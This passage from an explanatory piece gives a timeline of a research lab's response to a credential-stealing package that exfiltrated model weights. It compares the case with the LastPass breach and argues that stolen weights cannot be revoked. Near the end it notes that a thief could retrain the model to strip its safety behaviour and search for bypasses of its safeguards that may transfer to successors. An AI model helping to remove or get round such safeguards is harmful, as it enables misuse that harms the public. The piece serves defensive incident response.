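| 10:50 | They cut the job's network connection, save its code and stop it | It was sending out a one-terabyte checkpoint from the cluster's temporary disks |
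| 11:30 | They search for other installations of the package | A colleague has it too, and goes through the same steps |
| 14:00 | Both researchers get clean laptops, and then new credentials | |
| 15:00 | They read the storage logs | The unknown key downloaded a 16-gigabyte model on Monday at 17:20 |
| 16:00 | They notify the cloud provider, GitHub and the model hub | |
| 17:00 | They try every old credential from an outside computer | One old SSH key still works on a login machine that everyone had forgotten |

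The laboratory stopped the last thing the intruder was running an hour and 40 minutes after Mara's call. The intruder had already had access for nearly 18 hours. In that time, the job could have sent out at most 77 gigabytes at the capped speed, less than 8 percent of the large checkpoint. The intruder also stole the small model by copying it straight from the cloud store to their own machine, bypassing the gateway.

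The search at 11:30 delayed Mara's new credentials by a couple of hours. Without it, she would have received them before lunch, and a script in a folder she shares with the infected colleague might have sent them to the intruder by the afternoon. Only the test at 17:00 reveals something like the forgotten login machine. The machine would also have been missing from the laboratory's list of access paths, which somebody should correct the next morning.

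The day would have gone worse if Mara had waited to be sure her laptop was compromised. She had a warning about a package and no sign of trouble on the laptop. Most warnings like this will be false alarms, and responding to one will take a researcher half a day.

### What replacing credentials cannot undo

By the end of the day, the stolen logins no longer work, but the intruder can still use the 16-gigabyte model they copied. Replacing a credential changes what the service will accept from then on and has no effect on files already copied.

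According to OIPC's summary, LastPass confirmed on 15 December 2022 that a copy of the database had left its AWS account. Changing LastPass's keys after that could not make the copy unreadable, so its customers have remained at risk. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a Russian exchange received money that TRM Labs links to the stolen vaults as late as October 2025, three years after the last sign of the intruder at LastPass. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach* quotes TRM Labs as saying that the theft gave attackers a "multi-year window" to crack weak master passwords.

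Once a customer has changed every password in a stolen vault, a thief who cracks it can't use the old passwords. But the names, addresses and private notes in the stolen data remain as useful as before.

Stolen model weights are worse because they contain nothing to cancel. The thief can run the model without logging in to anything, retrain it to remove its safety behaviour and give it to others, and the laboratory will probably never see any of this. Training a new model doesn't disable the stolen copy, which loses value only as better models become available to whoever has it. That may take months if many other models are as good, and much longer if the stolen model has an unusual ability.

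After model weights are stolen, the laboratory can still cancel any credentials stored beside them, warn the people who would have to deal with misuse, and test the model to learn what a thief could do with it. Someone who has the weights can search at leisure for ways around the model's safeguards, and some of those may work on its successors, so the laboratory should look for them first. It should also decide in advance who will determine whether a checkpoint was stolen, because incomplete logs will often let people conclude that it wasn't. On 30 November 2022, LastPass told the ICO that it did not believe a high risk to its customers was likely, and 15 days later it confirmed that the database had been stolen.
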